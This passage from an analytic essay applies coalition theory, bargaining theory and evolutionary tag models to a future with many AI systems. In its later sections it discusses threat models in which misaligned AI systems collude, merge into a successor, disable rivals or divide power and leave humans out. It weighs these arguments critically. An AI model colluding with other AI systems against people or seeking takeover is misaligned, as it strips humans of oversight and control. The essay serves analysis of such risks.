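The three largest agents have 40, 26 and 25 votes, and any two of them have a majority. If a coalition divides the prize in proportion to votes, the agent with 26 votes gets 51% by joining the agent with 25, but only 39% by joining the agent with 40. The agent with 25 votes gets 49% by joining the agent with 26, but only 38% by joining the agent with 40. These two therefore choose each other, forming the smallest possible majority, 51 votes. They leave out the agent with the most votes because it would be entitled to over 60% of the prize in a coalition with either of them.

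Robert Axelrod's *Conflict of Interest* (1970) added goals to the theory by arguing that parties prefer partners next to them on the political scale, because such coalitions contain less conflict. He predicted a *minimal connected winning coalition*, whose members are neighbours on the scale and which would lose either its majority or its connectedness if any member left. In the example, the agents with 25 and 40 votes form one such coalition, and those with 26, 4 and 25 votes form the other. The agent with 4 votes is not needed for the majority but is included because it lies between the other two.

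The two theories give different weights to the prize and to goals. The agent with 25 votes can get 49% of the prize with a partner two steps away, or 38% with a partner one step away. It should choose the nearer partner only if each step closer is worth more to it than about 11% of the prize. A coalition that exists mainly to divide something valuable will tolerate members with distant goals as long as it needs their votes, and refuse those with similar goals if it doesn't.

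Real coalitions can be larger or smaller than Riker predicted. A leader who can't be sure that every member will vote as promised has reason to recruit a few extra. Small coalitions are also hard to maintain. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1974 that the forces that push coalitions toward the minimum size do not keep them there. In the example, the agent with 40 votes would otherwise get nothing, so it could offer the agent with 25 votes 55% of the prize and still come out ahead. The agent with 26 votes could then offer 60%, and so on.

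Kaare Strøm's *Minority Government and Majority Rule* (1990) found that roughly a third of governments in postwar parliamentary democracies lacked a majority. Such a government can survive if the parties outside it disagree too much to unite on a replacement. It may also win their votes on individual laws by offering policies they like. Both are hard to explain if parties care only about holding ministries.

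Lanny Martin and Randolph Stevenson tested the competing explanations together in *Government Formation in Parliamentary Democracies* (2001). Their data covered about 220 occasions when parties had to form a government, across 14 countries. For each occasion, they listed every government that could have formed, which for five parties means 31 combinations, and estimated how each feature of a combination affected its chances. In this kind of model, each extra unit of ideological distance multiplies a combination's odds relative to any rival by a fixed factor. If the factor were 0.8, for example, three extra units would roughly halve the odds.

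Governments with wider ideological divisions were less likely to form, even after allowing for their size. Minimal winning coalitions were more likely than others with the same ideological spread, so size and goals both had an effect. Parties in office also had a good chance of staying there together. *The Conditional Impact of Incumbency on Government Formation* (Martin and Stevenson, 2010) used new data from Europe and found that parties that had recently governed together were more likely to do so again, so experience of working together matters separately from goals. However, the advantage of the government in office disappeared if its members had quarrelled badly in public or had lost seats.

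This is the best statistical evidence that similar goals influence who joins a coalition when the members divide a prize. But it comes from an unusually safe setting. Parties publish their goals in manifestos, and voters may punish a party that teams up with an opponent. Most importantly, the losers keep their seats and can try again at the next election.

### Coalitions whose members may turn on one another

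Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin removed that safety in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, any group of agents with more than half of a coalition's power can expel the other members, who lose everything permanently. The survivors divide the benefits in proportion to their power, so each agent wants to be in the surviving coalition and wants that coalition to have as little total power as possible. The survivors then face the same choice. Nobody can make a *binding commitment*, a promise that the agent cannot later break or would lose by breaking.

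A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no part of it could profitably expel the rest and take over. Such coalitions can be found by starting with the smallest groups. A single agent is self-enforcing, but two agents with unequal power are not, because the stronger has more than half of the power and expels the weaker. Three agents are self-enforcing if none has more than half of their combined power. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because the stronger would then expel it.

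Suppose four agents have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to take over. These are all the coalitions that have enough:

| Coalition | Power | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| {3, 10}, {4, 10} or {5, 10} | 13 to 15 | 10 expels its partner |
| {3, 4, 10}, {3, 5, 10} or {4, 5, 10} | 17 to 19 | 10 has more than half and expels both partners |
| {3, 4, 5} | 12 | Nobody can profitably expel anyone |
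| All four | 22 | {3, 4, 5} expels 10 |

The three weaker agents, with strengths 3, 4 and 5, rule together and exclude the strongest. None of them will side with the strongest, because each knows that it would then be the next victim. The agents' goals play no part in this. The three could disagree about everything and still form this coalition, because it is the only one in which all of them are safe.

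The fear of being next can protect larger groups too. Among seven agents with nearly equal power, any four could expel the other three, but the weakest three of the four would then expel the strongest and be safe from one another. The strongest of the four can foresee this, so it will refuse to take part. Majorities of five or six would break up in the same way, so all seven stay. With six such agents, however, three can hold just over half the power and are safe once they take over, so the other three lose everything. Among agents with nearly equal power, the only self-enforcing coalitions have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on, with each size one more than twice the previous one.

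Real groups may well not follow that sequence, because it depends on every agent knowing everyone's power and reasoning through several rounds of betrayal. But the example shows that equal power alone is not enough to produce broad pluralism. It also shows that broad pluralism can arise without trust, since the seven keep one another in because none of them can trust a smaller group.

Binding commitments can remove this protection. In the coalition {3, 4, 5}, if the 3 and the 4 can promise never to turn on each other, they can expel the 5, because together they hold 7 of the 12 units of power. The 3's share then rises from 3/12 to 3/7. In the group of seven, any four agents that could bind themselves to each other would be able to take everything from the other three, which again produces Riker's smallest winning coalition. Commitments could also protect everyone, if all seven bound themselves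 before any four did. They would also help the strongest agent in the first example, which could then promise the 3 far more than the quarter the 3 gets from the other coalition.

Similar goals can partly substitute for a promise. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that expulsion is equally bad whoever is left in charge, but an agent that wants a certain state of the world may not mind losing power to another agent that wants the same thing. Suppose that ruling alone is worth 1 to the agent with power 5, and expulsion by an agent with hostile goals is worth 0. The coalition {3, 4, 5} gives it 5/12, or about 0.42. If a world run by the 10 alone is worth more than that to the 5, it should side with the 10. Together they have 15 of the 22 units of power, so the 3 and the 4 cannot stop them.

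The clearest way similar goals could produce exclusive blocs is probably by reducing the stronger members' fear of each other. In the self-enforcing coalition {3, 4, 5}, the weakest member (3) is safe only because the middle one (4) fears the strongest (5). If the two stronger members have close enough goals, the middle one has little to fear, and they can expel the weakest. The argument fails for rivals like Charles and Francis, who had good reason to fear each other.

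### Would the others unite against the strongest?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic about a world with many AI systems. In a December 2025 talk, Millidge argues that if one agent starts to take over, the others will band together and beat it (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*). Millidge compares this to ecosystems, where one species' success makes it worthwhile for others to specialise in countering it. The argument requires agents to have roughly equal power, but Millidge doesn't think a single leader would be fatal, because being "more powerful than anybody" is far from being more powerful than everybody.

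The example with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10 supports this. The three weaker agents would still unite to exclude the strongest if its power were anywhere between 5 and 12. It could rule alone only if its power exceeded 12, their combined total. But the margin may be small. If the three think its power is 10 when it is really 13, their attempt to stop it fails.

The outcome is different if the powers are 2, 3, 7 and 11. The three weaker agents have 12 units between them, enough to expel the strongest. But the 7 would then have more than half of the remaining power and would expel the 2 and the 3, so those two won't join. The 11 can't expel anyone without a partner, and no agent will partner with it, because it would have more than half of the power in any smaller coalition and would expel its partners next. All four therefore stay in, and the strongest agent keeps nearly half of the power with no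 coalition against it.

The two weakest agents are safe in this arrangement because the others need them to keep the 11 below half of the coalition's total power. In this case, weakening the strongest agent makes the coalition less inclusive. If its power falls from 11 to 8, the coalition {2, 7, 8} becomes self-enforcing, since the 8 has less than half of the total of 17, and its members expel the 3. The two strong agents prefer the 2 to the 3 because it takes a smaller share.

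Millidge also suggests that AI systems, unlike people, might merge with one another, and that this would change the game theory. It would, and the effects are hard to predict. Starting again from agents with power 3, 4, 5 and 10, suppose the 3 and the 4 merge into a single agent with power 7. The 5 would then refuse to help the 7 expel the 10, because the 7 would expel the 5 next. The three remaining agents therefore form a self-enforcing coalition, and the merger saves the 10 from exclusion. If the 5 joins the merger too, the combined agent has power 12 and can expel the 10.

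Very weak agents do badly in all of these cases. If an agent with a power of 0.1 joins the group of 2, 3, 7 and 11, the original four can expel it and remain just as safe from one another, so they have no reason to keep it. A commenter on Millidge's talk raised a related objection, that coalitions among machines might show trust and affection and still not include people. In the model, a weak party is protected only if it has enough power to change who holds a majority. Without that power, it would need to be valuable to the stronger members in some other way, such as by having goods to trade or sharing goals with at least one of them.

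Goals also affect whether the others can unite against a leader. Millidge's main example is an AI that cares only about making paper clips, in a world where most other AI systems don't share that goal. If this is the agent with power 11, the agents with power 2 and 3 might prefer to be ruled by the agent with power 7, whose goals they can live with. They might then help expel the leader even though they expected to lose their own power afterwards. A coalition against the strongest agent is therefore easiest to form when its members' goals are close to one another's and far from the leader's. If the goals of the agent with power 7 are as far from those of the two weaker agents as the leader's are, the weaker agents are safer leaving both stronger ones in place.

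## Bargains between agents with different goals

A weak agent can still join a coalition if it has something to trade, and trade works best between agents that want different things. Suppose two agents each hold one unit of X and one of Y. The first values a unit of X at 3 and a unit of Y at 1, and the second values them the other way round. If the first trades its Y for the second's X, the value each agent places on its own holdings rises from 4 to 6. If the two agents had the same valuations, no swap would make both better off.

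The gain shrinks as the agents' valuations converge. If each agent values its preferred good at 2.5 and the other good at 1.5, the same swap takes each of them only from 4 to 5. A trader should therefore look for a partner with very different priorities. The heating agents looked for partners with similar priorities because they had to share one temperature, whereas the traders each use their own goods and don't mind what the other does.

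Often an agent will mind how its partner uses what it gains. Suppose the second agent spends Y on a project that the first dislikes, and each unit spent makes the first agent worse off by 3. The swap still gives the first agent goods worth 2, but it also puts another unit of Y into the project, so the first agent would lose 1 overall and refuses. Goal distance therefore matters again for agents that care about the state of the world, because they have to consider what their partners will do with their gains.

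### Merging two goals

Instead of trading item by item, two agents could agree to act on a single goal made from both of theirs. The usual proposal is a weighted sum of their utility functions,

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1 and reflects bargaining power, which depends largely on how well each agent would do if the talks failed. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), imagines that very capable AI systems would do this by building a successor that pursues the weighted sum, and then giving it all their resources.

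In the trading example, the successor would have two units of X and two of Y to distribute. A unit of X adds 3w to the total if it goes to the first agent and 1 − w if it goes to the second, so the first agent gets both units whenever w is above 1/4. Likewise, the second agent gets both units of Y whenever w is below 3/4. Any weight between 1/4 and 3/4 gives each agent a payoff of 6, so agents with different priorities have little reason to bargain over the exact weight.

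Agents that compete for the same goods have strong reason to bargain. If both agents value X and Y at 2 a unit, the successor gives everything to whichever agent has the larger weight. At w = 0.6, the first agent gets 8 and the second gets nothing, although the second could have kept goods worth 4 by staying out of the agreement. Their agreement would need another term, such as a guaranteed minimum for each agent.

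Merging also requires a common scale. If the first agent reports all its utilities at ten times their true size while w stays at 1/2, the successor gives it all four units. So the agents need some way to check one another's reports. They also have to verify that the successor pursues the agreed sum, and neither can hold back resources in case it doesn't. Ruthenis concedes that each party might tamper with the successor in its own favour, but expects superintelligent systems to solve the problem, since states sometimes conclude treaties and cryptography might supply guarantees. Nobody has built such systems, so this expectation is a guess.

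### Why bargains fail

Wars pose the same puzzle on a larger scale. Fighting causes losses on both sides, so both could do better by agreeing in advance on the division the fighting would have produced. The political scientist James Fearon made this the starting point of a theory of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, A would win a fight with a probability of 60%, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 if they fought. Fighting is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B on average, and both prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon argues that explaining a war requires showing not only that a state expected to gain from it, but also why the state couldn't get a better deal without fighting.

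This applies even to Charles and Francis, whose utilities over Milan had a correlation of −1. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting lowers each king's utility by 1. War is then worth 4 to each king, while leaving the duke in charge is worth 5. Adding war to the list of outcomes raises the correlation only to −0.97, but both kings now prefer a deal that leaves the duke in charge to fighting. Agents with very distant goals can still have something to bargain about.

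Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational parties might miss such a deal. One is private information. If A and B each believe they have a 65% chance of winning, each expects 55 from fighting, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. They can't correct the mistake just by talking, because a weak party also gains by claiming to be strong. AI systems might be able to show one another their code, but this would help only if each could be sure that the other would run the code it had shown.

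The other reason is that a promise may not be binding. Suppose the prize yields 100 a year for ten years, the winner of a fight keeps all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting. B has a 40% chance of winning today, but A is growing stronger, and B's chance will fall to 10% next year. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 to B and 590 to A. Both would do better if A gave B 40 a year, which would leave B with 400 and A with 600 over the ten years.

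After a year, though, A has no reason to keep up its concessions. B could then get only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80 by fighting for what remains, so A doesn't have to offer more than that. Even if A gave up the whole of the first year's 100, B could count on only 180, so B fights now. Fearon concludes that such preventive wars come from the inability to make a binding commitment, and that a shift in power wouldn't cause them by itself. An AI system whose rival is due for a large upgrade could be in B's position.

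A third possible reason is that the prize can't be divided. Fearon found this less convincing, since the parties can usually take turns, draw lots or make payments on some other issue. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, agrees and puts more weight on broken promises as a danger in the race to build advanced AI. Drawing lots also depends on the loser keeping a promise. A coin toss for Milan is worth 5 to each king beforehand, but the loser then has nothing and could get 4 by going to war.

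Similar goals would make broken promises less harmful, just as they make expulsion from a coalition less harmful. But much of the gain from a bargain comes from differences between the agents, so an agent may have to trade off the size of that gain against how safely it can rely on the other side.

### Gathering round a proposal

Many bargains are over a single policy that will apply to everyone. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) models how coalitions form around such policies, which it calls *deliberative coalition formation*. Agents and proposals are points in a space, and one point is the *status quo*, the policy that stays in force unless enough agents unite behind another. An agent approves any proposal closer to its ideal than the status quo. Among these, it would rather support a proposal with a large following than one it likes better.

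Coalitions can change in four ways:

- A single agent moves to a coalition at least as large as its own.
- A whole coalition adopts another's proposal.
- Two coalitions merge behind a new proposal that all their members approve.
- Two coalitions compromise: those members who approve a new proposal form a larger coalition around it and leave the rest behind.

The second kind of move is enough to find the proposal with the widest approval when the agents lie on a line, but it may not be when they lie in a plane. Suppose the status quo is at (0, 0), agents at (−3, 3) and (−3, 4) support the proposal (−3, 3), and agents at (3, 3) and (3, 4) support (3, 3). Neither pair approves the other's proposal, but all four agents approve (0, 3), so the pairs can merge.

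If an agent at (−4, 0) joins the first coalition and one at (4, 0) joins the second, the two coalitions can no longer merge. Each newcomer approves its own coalition's proposal, but it is 5 away from (0, 3) and only 4 away from the status quo. The original four compromise on (0, 3) and abandon the newcomers, whose goals haven't changed and who were acceptable partners until a larger alliance became available.

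Elkind and colleagues allow only those three proposals in this example. If the agents could propose anything, (−0.5, 1) would win the approval of five of the six agents, all except the one at (4, 0). More of them can accept it because it is much closer to the status quo. A group can find a proposal that all its members approve whenever they all lie on the same side of some line through the status quo. The agents at (−4, 0) and (4, 0) want opposite changes, so no proposal can satisfy both.

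Agents can also exclude one another when all their goals are equally far apart. Suppose there are four agents and four issues, and each agent wants to change a different issue by 1 and leave the other three alone. The ideal policies of any two agents are then about 1.41 apart. Let an agent's loss be the squared distance between its ideal policy and the actual one, so each agent's loss under the status quo is 1. If two agents compromise by moving each of their issues by 1/2, each gets half of the change it wanted and half of one it didn't, so its loss falls to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Each outsider gets two half-changes it didn't want and no change on its own issue, so its loss rises to 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5.

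| Policy | Loss to each member | Loss to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 1 for every agent | |
| Compromise of two | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Compromise of three | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Compromise of all four | 0.75 | No outsiders |

Among four agents whose goals are all equally far apart, two that can impose a policy do best by excluding the other two, who end up worse off than if nothing had changed. Goal similarity can't explain this coalition, whose best size for its members depends on how many agents are needed to change the policy. If three are needed, the best coalition has three members, and if all four are needed, nobody is left out. In the model of Elkind and colleagues, all four would unite, but only because the agents there prefer a larger following to a better policy.

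Uncertainty about who will win also makes the wider compromise more attractive. Suppose the four agents split into two rival pairs, and only one pair can win. If each pair is equally likely to win, each agent's expected loss is 1, which is worse than its loss of 0.75 under an agreement among all four. An agent should choose its pair over the wider agreement only if that pair's chance of winning is above 75%.

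Bringing two agents' goals closer together does not lower that 75% threshold in this example. If the second agent's ideal moves to (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), near the first agent's at (1, 0, 0, 0), a compromise between the two leaves each with a loss of only 0.1, which makes them obvious partners. But the four-way compromise also suits them better than before, with a loss of 0.45 each, and defeat by the other pair still means a loss of 1.5. The first agent should therefore still exclude the other pair only if its own chance of winning is above 75%. The agents' goals determine who pairs up here, but whether a pair should exclude the others depends on its odds of winning.

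### Finding the compromise

So far, the agents have always been able to find the best proposal. This gets harder when the issues are yes-or-no questions, because a proposal can't change an issue partway. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three issues and five agents, in which one proposal would win three supporters. The agents have already formed coalitions of one, two and two, and no two of these coalitions can form a group larger than two. They can reach the better proposal only if all three coalitions negotiate at once.

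Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022), in *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation*, proved that the number of coalitions that may have to negotiate together grows exponentially with the number of issues. Even deciding whether some proposal would satisfy everyone is *NP-complete* for yes-or-no issues, so no known method is fast in every case. A series of compromises between two coalitions at a time can also take exponentially many steps. But these are worst cases, and with ten issues, a computer can check all 1,023 alternatives to the status quo almost instantly.

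Language models can help agents reach compromises on written proposals. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon gave each simulated agent an ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming, and measured disagreement by converting the sentences into lists of numbers and comparing them. In every round, a mediator running on GPT-3.5 suggested a new sentence to two coalitions. When it wrote ten candidates and picked the one nearest to the average of the two positions, weighted by coalition size, a majority coalition formed after 4.8 rounds on average. It took 7.5 rounds with a single candidate and 41.8 with random sentences.

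The simulated agents voted by computed distance, so the experiment shows how quickly a model can write a midpoint compromise, but not whether anyone with a stake in the text would accept it. The mediator knew every agent's ideal, and no agent lied about its preferences. The mediator also paired each coalition it picked with the nearest other one, which made it easier for agents with similar goals to find one another. Because a run ended once a majority agreed, almost half of the agents could end up with no influence on the final text. Briman and colleagues list protection for minorities as future work.

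They also tested a rule that nobody could leave a coalition unless enough of its members approved the new proposal. The resulting compromises were closer to their supporters' ideals. But when agents also voted strictly by distance, some runs had no majority after 10,000 rounds.

### Would AI systems ally with one another and leave people out?

AI systems with different goals might cooperate at the expense of people if they can gain by it. Ruthenis argues that they would, in an essay replying to the idea that people could stay in control by playing such systems off against one another. Ruthenis compares people to a tribe that tries to bargain with two colonial powers. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe and understand each other far better. Whatever the tribe offers one of them, the other has time to make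 a better offer, and eventually they agree to divide the land.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, similarly argues that superintelligent systems can gain by cooperating unless their goals are almost exactly opposed. He expects systems that intelligent to find a way to do so. In his view, people would be left out because they couldn't predict the systems' behaviour well enough to be reliable parties to the deal.

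Neither argument relies on the AI systems having similar goals. But people and AI systems could also gain from trading with each other, so both arguments depend on some other difference between them. Ruthenis says the difference is how easily the parties can negotiate, but Fearon's analysis suggests that this wouldn't be enough. Parties that negotiate easily can still have reasons to lie about their strength, and a party that is growing stronger can still break its promises later. Ruthenis and Yudkowsky therefore also have to assume that AI systems could make commitments to one another that they couldn't make to people. The merged successor that Ruthenis describes would be one way to do this. People couldn't take part in it because they don't know how to state their values formally or check whether a system holds them.

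Ruthenis adds that the systems could teach people how to do this but would have no motive, since they would then have to give people a share too. This assumes that the future is a fixed prize to which people add nothing. The argument is much weaker while the systems depend on people to run power stations and make chips.

The colonial comparison only partly matches history. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay objects that the colonial powers mostly fought one another, and that native peoples joined different sides with very different results. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, and the commenter thinks their choice of allies was probably part of the reason. The commenter also predicts that AI systems would split into two blocs. Those with goals partly in line with human interests would side with people, and the others would unite against them out of necessity, then turn on one another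 if they won. This forecast gives similar goals a larger role than any other forecast in the dispute.

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein also think that people might keep some influence in a world with several superintelligent systems, much as small states do within alliances. If each new system had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a world run by one system would have a 10% chance of being safe, while a world with many would almost certainly contain some advocates for people. They admit that people could still die as bystanders in a war between the systems. Another difficulty is that a tenth of the systems may not hold a tenth of the power. In the model of self-enforcing coalitions, a minority is safe only if the others need it to keep a stronger member in check.

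Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Ruthenis and Yudkowsky. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that secret cooperation among advanced AI systems would be fragile. His later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, repeats the argument that such cooperation gets harder when there are more systems and they differ more in their knowledge, roles and objectives, and easier when they have similar histories and goals.

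The number of systems can matter a great deal if a scheme fails when any one of them refuses to join. If ten systems each have a 90% chance of joining and decide independently, all ten will join only 35% of the time. With twenty systems, the figure is 12%. But if all twenty were copies of one model, they might nearly always make the same choice, and the chance that they all join would be close to 90%. Schemes that need only some of the systems are also much harder to prevent than schemes that need all of them.

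Drexler's argument also assumes that someone decides which systems work together and what each one does. A company can do this for the systems it runs, but nobody can do it in an open setting. Drexler and Ruthenis are therefore partly describing different situations, since Drexler considers specialised systems with assigned tasks and Ruthenis considers independent agents with lasting goals of their own. Ruthenis's colonial powers could make deals because they met repeatedly. Another commenter on the essay points out that a system that answers one request and then forgets it has no such opportunity.

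Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* that conventions, norms and institutions can hold diverse societies together without people first agreeing on values. Members of opposing parties can pass laws because they follow the legislature's rules. People obey rules they dislike because they accept the process that produced them, fear punishment, benefit from the system as a whole, or are used to it. Leibo and colleagues think that AI systems with different goals could operate under similar arrangements, and that safety depends more on these arrangements than on giving every system the right goals.

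Such institutions would solve the problem that made B fight. If a court could force A to go on paying 40 a year, both sides would keep the better deal. But the court would have to be stronger than A even after A had grown. Leibo and colleagues accept a version of this condition. In their account, stable societies spread power across many centres of authority, and the main danger is that one agent or a tightly knit coalition gains overwhelming power.

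Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of when power would stay spread out. The first advanced system takes over if it can prepare an attack before the second has prepared a defence. If the second system is 15 days behind, needs 3 days to prepare its defence, and faces an attack that takes 30 days to prepare, it is ready in time. If it is 60 days behind and the attack takes only 6 days to prepare, it is too late. The systems' goals don't affect either result, provided the first system wants to disable its rivals.

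Leibo and colleagues also consider AI systems powerful enough to ignore or manipulate the institutions meant to restrain them. They recommend decentralised institutions that become stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but don't explain how to build them. Human institutions developed among people who needed one another and were rarely strong enough to defy everyone else. Some AI systems may be in the same position, and the comparison with human societies suits them well. But an AI system that could do without the others would have much less reason to follow the rules.

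## Recognising similar agents: labels, evolution and copied decisions

The heating agents could sort themselves by preferred temperature because each knew what the others preferred. Agents can seldom see one another's goals this easily, so they usually have to judge by a tag, such as a model name, or by a record of past choices. Researchers have studied the simplest version of this problem for decades, using models in which an agent decides whether to help another after seeing only its tag.

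### When help can spread

Most of these models come from *evolutionary game theory*, in which each agent has a fixed strategy and need not reason about what to do. Agents meet and earn payoffs, and strategies that earn more leave more copies. In biology, the copies are offspring. Szabó and Fáth note in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that social scientists use the same approach to study social learning and changes in custom. It would also fit a population of AI agents whose users keep only the configurations that perform best.

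The usual test is the *donation game*, in which an agent can give up an amount c so that another agent gains a larger amount b. With c = 1 and b = 3, two agents that help each other gain 2 each, and two that refuse gain nothing. If only one helps, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. An agent is always better off by 1 if it refuses, whatever the other agent does, which makes this a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When agents meet at random, helpers and refusers receive equal help but only the helpers give anything up, so the helpers die out.

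Helpers can survive if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. Suppose a helper meets other helpers in a fraction p of its encounters, and a refuser meets helpers in a fraction q. The helper gains an average of pb − c per encounter and the refuser gains qb, so helping spreads when (p − q) × b is greater than c. In the example, p must exceed q by more than a third.

Helpers can also use a tag to recognise whom to help. The biologist W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its bearers a visible mark and makes them help others with that mark. Biologists now call this the *green beard effect*. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) gives a real example from a social amoeba, which has a gene for a single cell-surface protein that lets carriers both recognise and help one another.

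### Waves of tolerance

*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) tested whether an arbitrary tag could support cooperation. Each of its 100 simulated agents has a tolerance and a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1. In every generation, each agent meets three others at random and helps those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Each agent then compares its score with that of another random agent, and the one with the higher score leaves an offspring with the same tag and tolerance. One offspring in ten gets a new random tag, and one in ten gets a slightly altered tolerance.

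These agents have no memory and rarely meet twice, so none of them can help another in order to be helped back. They still helped in 73.6% of encounters, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, though the rate rose and fell in waves.

At the start, the average tolerance was about 0.5 and agents helped in about 67% of encounters. Less tolerant agents received as much help as others but gave less, so they spread. By generation 70 of a typical run, the average tolerance had dropped to 0.02 and the rate of helping to 43%. By chance, a few intolerant agents had nearly the same tag. They helped one another and multiplied until 75 to 80% of the population had tags within each other's tolerance, and helping became common again.

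Once a cluster succeeds, its members meet few outsiders, so low tolerance no longer brings much advantage. Random changes then gradually raise tolerance, which makes the cluster easier to exploit. Suppose every member has a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.027, the average near the end of a cluster's life, and a mutant appears with a tag of 0.52 and a tolerance of 0.005. The others all help the mutant but it helps none of them, so it scores about 3 per generation while they score 2.7. Its descendants inherit its tag, help one another and replace the old cluster. Helping becomes less common during the changeover and then recovers.

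Each wave brings a new exclusive bloc, but goal similarity doesn't explain who belongs to it, because every agent in the model wants the same thing for itself and all the goal distances are therefore equal. One cluster dominates at a time, so the outcome isn't pluralism either. Average tolerance was at most 0.025, on a tag scale of length 1, in every setting that Riolo and colleagues reported. Cooperation also depended on frequent contact and on helpers giving up little. The rate of helping fell to 4.3% when agents had two encounters per generation instead of three, and to 2.2% when helping reduced the helper's fitness by 0.6.

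*A minimal model for tag-based cooperation* (Traulsen and Schuster, 2003) explained the waves with only two tags, red and blue, and two strategies, helping everyone or helping only one's own colour. Suppose the whole population is red, a fraction q of it helps everyone, and costs and benefits are as before. Each red agent earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 per encounter. A blue newcomer that helps only blues earns q, because it receives help from the reds that help everyone and has no other blues to help. Blue can therefore invade once more than 90% of the reds help everyone.

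Unless something keeps raising tolerance, the reds never reach that point, and one colour holds the population for good. In the original program, tolerance was pushed up by a technical detail: it couldn't fall below zero, so 50.0% of the mutations raised it and only 39.8% lowered it. The waves are therefore less general than they look, and the simpler prediction is that one tag dominates permanently.

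### Refusing one's own kind

More seriously, the floor at zero meant that no agent could refuse to help another with an identical tag. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, reran the simulation with tolerance allowed to go slightly below zero, so that an agent could refuse everyone. The average rate of helping fell from 73.6% to 1.48%. Agents with the same tag again faced a Prisoner's Dilemma, and free riders, which took help without giving it, spread through each cluster.

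In a published reply, Riolo and colleagues reproduced this result but argued that the change had made mutations into total refusers unusually common. When such mutations were rarer, cooperation could survive, depending on the number of encounters and how much helpers gave up. They accepted that refusers can invade any one cluster, but thought cooperation depends on whether new clusters of reliable helpers form quickly enough to replace those that refusers have ruined.

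Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity*, worked out when this happens. In their model, each agent's tag is a whole number, and an offspring's tag is the same as its parent's or one higher or lower. Helpers help only agents with exactly the same tag, and refusers help nobody. If tags change often and strategies rarely, two agents with the same tag probably have a recent common ancestor, and so probably have the same strategy.

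The result depends on three probabilities for agents picked at random:

- z, that two agents have the same tag;
- g, that two agents have the same tag and the same strategy;
- h, that two agents have the same tag and a third has the same strategy as one of them.

When payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction, helpers outnumber refusers on average if

bg − cz > (b − c)h

Let m be the population size times the chance that an offspring adopts a random strategy. For a large population and a small m, g = z(1 − m/2) and h = z(1 − (2 + √3)m/4). After substitution, z and m cancel, which leaves

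b/c > 1 + 2/√3 ≈ 2.15

So the recipient has to gain at least 2.15 times what the helper gives up. The threshold rises to 2.57 times if, on average, one agent in the population picks a random strategy every two generations.

Kroumi (2026), in *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces*, modelled agents with a limited set of tags arranged in a ring, or in a grid whose edges join up. The threshold for cooperation to evolve becomes infinitely high if tags change very slowly, because nearly everyone then has the same tag, or very quickly, because distant relatives keep arriving at the same tag by accident. Agents in this model are also less likely to help others whose tags are further from their own, and the threshold falls as they become choosier.

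More tags also make cooperation easier. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) gives the threshold with K tags as (K + 1)/(K − 1) if mutations are rare, which is 3 for two tags, 1.67 for four and 1.29 for eight. The formula applies when an agent's tag and strategy change together. If agents inherit the two separately, the threshold becomes very high when mutations are rare. AI systems would probably be a mixture of these cases. A model's name and trained habits arrive together in a release, but a user can rewrite its instructions without changing its name.

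### Neighbours with the same tag

The best-known tag model adds geography. In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod placed agents with four possible tags on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each agent interacts with its immediate neighbours and follows one of four strategies:

- help everyone;
- help only agents with its own tag;
- help only agents with other tags;
- help nobody.

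An agent's chance of reproducing falls by one percentage point when it gives help and rises by three when it receives help. Offspring settle in an empty cell next to their parent. By the end of the runs, 76% of agents helped only agents with their own tag, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

These agents could refuse to help others with the same tag, so Roberts and Sherratt's objection does not apply. The result depends on offspring staying near their parents. A neighbour with the same tag is therefore probably a relative, and relatives tend to have the same strategy. In a companion paper, Hammond and Axelrod (2005) concluded that tags alone may not sustain widespread cooperation unless agents already favour others like themselves.

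In *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, Bausch (2015) found that agents in Hammond and Axelrod's own model cooperated more when there were no groups at all, so cooperation there did not require favouritism. Favouritism can therefore spread through a population even though the population would do better without it. The results also varied with the assumptions about geography.

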